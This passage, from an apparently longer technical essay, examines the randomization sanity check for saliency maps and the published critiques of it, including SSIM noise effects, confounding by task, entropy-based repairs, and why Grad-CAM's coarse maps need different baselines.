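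| Weights for the upper cell | Contributions | HiResCAM, finished | Grad-CAM, before ReLU | Grad-CAM, finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained: 2 and 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 0 | 2.5, 2 | 1, 0.8 |
| Random: −1 and 3 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 2.5 | 0.2, 1 |

The lower cell cannot affect the score, whatever the weights are, but Grad-CAM highlights it both before and after randomization. Grad-CAM still passes the test because randomization reverses its ranking of the two cells, giving a rank correlation of −1, the lowest possible. HiResCAM is correct both times but fails the test here because its final map doesn't change.

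This case is extreme because the head uses only one cell. If it used many, random weights would rearrange HiResCAM's map too. The false highlights are less unusual, because a theorem by Taimeskhanov and colleagues predicts them on average over random draws of the weights.

Passing the test rules out one fault, a map that depends only on the image. An edge detector has this fault and would always fail. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* used the test mainly to catch methods that behave like edge detectors, and for that purpose failing matters more than passing. Later critics have disputed what failing means too.

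### Does the verdict depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that two maps can be similar because both are correct. An MNIST picture contains only a digit. A trained network should respond to the digit, and so might a random one, since random convolutional layers often form a reasonable representation of a picture. A good method would then highlight the digit for both networks and appear to fail the test. They suspect this also happens to a lesser degree on ImageNet, where photographs often show one centred object.

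They express the problem in the language of causal inference. The choice of task affects the weights, because the network trains on that task, and it also affects which pictures the experimenters use for the test. The task is therefore a confounder, a common cause that can distort the apparent effect of the weights on the map. Their correction compares the trained and random networks separately for each task $t$ and then averages:

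$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big( S(x; M_t) - S(x; M') \big) \Pr(T = t \mid X = x).$$

Here $S(x; M)$ is the heatmap for picture $x$ and network $M$, $M_t$ is the network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The last factor is the probability that the picture came from task $t$. The original test is the special case that includes only natural tasks, such as naming the digit.

Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks that should make a trained network depend more than a random one on a particular part of the image. In the first, they deleted the bottom half of about half the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. On whole digits, this network's Guided Backpropagation maps clearly differed from a random network's.

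The second experiment used images of digits with a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing added. One network learned to identify what had been added, if anything, and another to identify the digit, both with 99% accuracy. The Guided Backpropagation map and the plain gradient both highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

The third experiment used pairs of small ImageNet photographs, placed in random order. One photograph in each pair came from a group of five classes that included espresso, and the other came from a group of five that included baboon. The correct answer was always the class from the first group. Yona and Greenfeld fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on the pairs to an accuracy of about 77%. In their example, both methods highlighted only the espresso for the fine-tuned network. Both methods highlighted both photographs for a ResNet-18 with random weights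 and for one trained on ImageNet but not fine-tuned on the pairs.

So Guided Backpropagation does respond to what a network has learned, at least on these tasks. The evidence is a set of example maps judged by eye, without similarity scores, and it doesn't include Grad-CAM. The earlier complaint about the bone X-ray also still holds, because a doctor can't switch to a task that suits the method better. The method can depend on the weights in general and still be useless for detecting that this particular network has learned nothing.

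Yona and Greenfeld accept that nobody should use a method that ignores the model. But they worry that, once the tasks are fair, the test may be too weak to separate the methods people actually use. If a method needs only one suitable task to pass, nearly every method will pass. This is a more modest conclusion than saying Guided Backpropagation is fine.

### Noise gets the best score

Binder and colleagues started from the fact that two kinds of test rank heatmap methods differently. In their randomization experiments, Guided Backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did worse than the gradient, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients. They then took the 30 regions that each method rated highest and replaced them, one after another, with patches from a blurred copy of the picture. Replacing the regions chosen by Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP lowered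 the predicted probability much more than replacing those chosen by the other three methods.

One cause Binder and colleagues identify is the similarity score, SSIM, which contains the covariance of the two maps. Two unrelated noise patterns have a covariance of zero, and they prove that, setting aside negative covariances, zero covariance gives the lowest expected SSIM. A program that ignores the network and outputs random noise would therefore get a nearly perfect score on the randomization test.

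Adding noise to a real explanation also helps a method pass the test. Suppose a method's maps before and after randomization have a correlation of 0.8. If we add independent noise to each map, with the same variance as the map, the correlation drops to 0.4. With three times that variance, it drops to 0.2. The method now looks far more sensitive to the weights, although the noise has only made its maps harder to read.

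Switching to another measure doesn't solve this. Binder and colleagues prove similar results for rank correlation and for the mean squared difference between maps, after scaling each map so that its average squared value is 1. Two unrelated maps with means of zero then have an expected squared difference of 1 + 1 = 2. In their experiments, the gradient and Integrated Gradients came close to 2, the value expected from pure noise.

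That doesn't prove that the gradient is wrong. The gradient is exactly the rate at which the model's class score responds to each pixel. In deep networks, this rate varies so erratically from pixel to pixel that it resembles noise. The randomization test's score can't distinguish a change caused by new weights from noise that was already there, so it can't be used to rank methods.

The blurring test is also imperfect, for the reasons given earlier about perturbation tests, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. They still prefer it to randomization in one respect, because it changes the image but examines the trained network that someone wants to use, while randomization replaces that network with one nobody would deploy.

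### Some similarity is correct

Their second argument is about the order of randomization. The cascade starts at the top, so the lower layers stay trained for much of the test. The network can be written as $f(x) = g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the trained lower part and $g$ is the upper part being randomized. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to some feature of the picture, no choice of $g$ can make the network respond to it. So a faithful map must leave that feature dark both before and after $g$ is randomized.

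They show this on VGG-16 by keeping everything up to layer 12, randomizing the rest with five different seeds and explaining the result with LRP. The maps still marked facial features, the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick, but not the lake, the skin or the grass. An explanation of layer 12 without the layers above it already showed much of the same pattern.

Large activations tend to stay important as well. Take two groups of activations entering a neuron with random weights, where every activation in the first group is at least $K$ times as large as any in the second. Suppose the first group's total contribution is positive. Binder and colleagues' theorem gives an upper limit on the probability that the second group contributes at least as much:

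$$P = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi} \arctan\left( \frac{K}{\gamma} \right), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{n_S}{n_L}},$$

where $n_L$ and $n_S$ are the numbers of large and small activations. For groups of equal size, the limit is about 10% when $K$ is 3 and about 3% when $K$ is 10. If the small group has four times as many members, the second figure rises to about 6%.

Networks with skip connections, such as ResNets, keep even more of their original signal when a layer is randomized. A skip connection copies a layer's input past the next few layers and adds it back in. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single convolutional layer near the end of a ResNet-34, its 1,000 class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, and the LRP maps barely changed. The maps were right to change so little, since most of the signal had bypassed the random layer. A method whose maps changed more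 would have scored better on this single-layer version of the test, but it would have been less faithful to the model.

Binder and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM, but their argument about the order of randomization fits it closely, because the first stage of randomization keeps all the trained feature maps. Grad-CAM's rather high SSIM on Inception v3 may therefore be partly correct behaviour and partly an effect of using small windows on smooth maps. If so, the result is weaker evidence against Grad-CAM than it seems. Similarly, a very low similarity would not have counted for much in its favour.

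*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* concludes that the similarity score can show only whether randomization affects the map, and shouldn't be used to rank two methods that both pass. The paper's 2022 abstract says people often overestimate the test and use it as a sole criterion. The published abstract is milder and warns against overinterpreting the test as a "primary criterion".

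### Two repaired tests

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two fixes for these problems. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) tested them on ten explanation methods, including Grad-CAM. The tests used VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on ImageNet, and LeNet, a small network, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

The first repair reduces noise by averaging the heatmaps from 50 slightly disturbed copies of the picture before comparing the trained and randomized networks. The experimenters also randomize from the bottom up, so that trained lower layers can't carry information into the random ones.

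Averaging strongly raised the SSIM of the gradient methods, so they looked less sensitive to the weights, but it barely affected Guided Backpropagation or one version of LRP, as Binder and colleagues' argument predicts. The largest SSIM gap between any two methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Noise therefore explains part of the original ranking, but most of the spread between methods remained.

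The second repair drops the pairwise comparison. It sorts a heatmap's values into $B$ bins, computes the share $p_i$ of values in each bin, and measures the map's complexity by the entropy

$$\xi = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i \log p_i.$$

The entropy is low when most values fall into one bin and high when they spread evenly over many. The score is the relative rise in entropy after all the weights are randomized, $(\xi_{\text{random}} - \xi_{\text{trained}}) / \xi_{\text{trained}}$. The reasoning is that a random network's predictions are less certain, so the entropy of a map that reflects the network should rise.

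The rankings changed a lot, with Guided Backpropagation moving above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result. Hedström and colleagues also included a control that generates random heatmaps. In some settings, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and another version of LRP ranked below it. The margins were small, and no method was best in every setting.

That result counts less against Grad-CAM than it seems to, because entropy depends on which values a map contains and not on where they are. If randomization moves the only bright cell of a four-cell map from the top left to the bottom right, the entropy stays the same and the score is zero. The random control should also score about zero, because it never uses the network. Grad-CAM's rank just below the control means only that its values did not become more varied, which a ReLU could cause by setting much of a randomized map to zero.

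The repaired tests are somewhat more reliable than the original. Hedström and colleagues rated each test from 0 to 1 by whether its results stayed stable under slight disturbances and changed under severe ones. The entropy test rated highest in nine of 16 comparisons, and the smoothed test in the other seven. But many of the differences in rating were within the measurement's own variation, and the highest rating overall was 0.74.

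Under the strictest reading of the test, a method passes if its maps change at all when the model's weights change. All ten methods passed, even Guided Backpropagation, so this reading no longer separates Grad-CAM from the methods that supposedly failed. The original verdict on Guided Backpropagation is best read as "changes too little to be useful on ordinary pictures", which is a matter of degree and depends on the measure.

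### Smooth maps need their own baseline

Grad-CAM's smooth maps can get a high SSIM even when they highlight different objects. The smoothed test indirectly supports this, because the noisy methods' SSIM rose once averaging had cleaned their maps. Grad-CAM is therefore at a disadvantage against noisy methods when they are compared on SSIM.

Rank correlation has a different problem with coarse maps, which is that unrelated maps can correlate by chance. An enlarged Grad-CAM map on Inception v3 has 299 × 299 pixels, but they all come from 64 cells. Two unrelated sets of 64 independent values typically have a rank correlation about 0.13 above or below zero, compared with about 0.003 if all 89,401 pixels were independent. Neighbouring cells also tend to have similar values, which makes chance correlations between Grad-CAM maps even larger.

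For a single picture, a rank correlation of 0.2 is strong evidence that two noisy pixel maps are really similar, but between two Grad-CAM maps it could easily arise by chance. Averaging over many pictures helps only if the experimenters also draw new random weights, since a single draw can shift the correlations for many pictures in the same direction.

The 2018 study's baseline, a comparison with random noise, suits noisy maps but not Grad-CAM. A better baseline would come from summing the same feature maps with many sets of random channel weights and measuring how similar the results are to each other. If the trained map resembles the random ones as much as they resemble each other, the trained weights have no visible effect on it.

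### Grad-CAM has less of the network to explain

The comparison between Grad-CAM and pixel-level methods is also unequal in a more basic way, because they explain different amounts of the network. Grad-CAM usually starts from the last feature maps, so it explains only the head, whereas Guided Backpropagation and Gradient × Input go back through every layer to the pixels. Rao and colleagues point out that Grad-CAM's task is much easier, and that later layers also give better-located features.

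To compare the methods fairly, Rao and colleagues applied each one at the input, at a middle layer and at the last convolutional layer, and scored it on the Grid Pointing Game. At the input, Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients did poorly. Their positive values were nearly as likely to fall outside the correct photograph as inside it. At the last layer, both did about as well as Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did badly when applied to earlier layers. The extended study found the same pattern across seven networks, with Grad-CAM doing poorly except near the end of the network. LRP did well at every depth, though its results depended heavily on the choice of rules.

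Much of the difference at the input was noise. Rao and colleagues blurred the Integrated Gradients maps with a filter 257 pixels wide, on pictures 448 pixels wide. On VGG-11, the blurred maps located the right photograph better than Grad-CAM at the last layer. The two methods also succeeded and failed on the same pictures more often, and the rank correlation between their scores rose from 0.34 to 0.80. On VGG-19, it rose from 0.30 to 0.78 in the extended study. Blurring also helped Gradient × Input on these networks, but not on networks with batch normalization.

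These experiments measure localization, so they don't show how the methods would rank under randomization at a shared layer. The formulas do show this for one pair, Gradient × Input and Grad-CAM. Gradient × Input at the last feature maps is HiResCAM, which is the same as Grad-CAM on a network with average pooling. If the 2018 study took its Grad-CAM maps directly before Inception v3's pooling, then Grad-CAM, which passed, and Gradient × Input, whose maps kept the picture's outline, were the same formula applied at different depths, apart from Grad-CAM's ReLU and enlargement.

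The depth matters because cascading randomization eventually changes the feature maps but never the input image. Grad-CAM therefore passes the test on such a network because of the layer it explains, not because of gradient averaging, which has no effect there.

### How recent work uses the test

*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, says that an explanation which stays the same under randomization is likely to be generic and to reveal little about the model's reasoning. This claim about failing the test is sound as long as "likely" allows for exceptions such as Yona and Greenfeld's single digits and ResNets that bypass a random layer. But the review lists the test under fidelity, so a reader might take a pass as evidence that heatmaps are faithful, which the claim doesn't support.

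*On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of classifiers for satellite and aerial images, uses the entropy version. It describes its randomization metrics as a way to ensure that explanations are not artifacts of specific parameter settings. This is backwards, since the explanation of a trained network should depend on that network's specific parameters, but the formula is correct. A high score shows that a method's values become more varied when the network is random, but not that the method highlights the right field or building in the trained network's maps, because the entropy would be the same if every value were in the wrong place.

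The study pairs this with a check called Random Logit, which leaves the weights alone and computes the SSIM between the maps for the correct class and another class. A low SSIM counts as good, and a method whose maps look the same for every class deserves suspicion. But a faithful method can also do badly. In the earlier two-class example, the four cells contributed 8, 0, 0 and −3 to one class score and 8, 0, 0 and −5 to the other. Both finished HiResCAM maps have one bright cell, at top left, which is correct because only that cell raised either score. The maps are therefore identical, and their SSIM is 1, the worst possible result.
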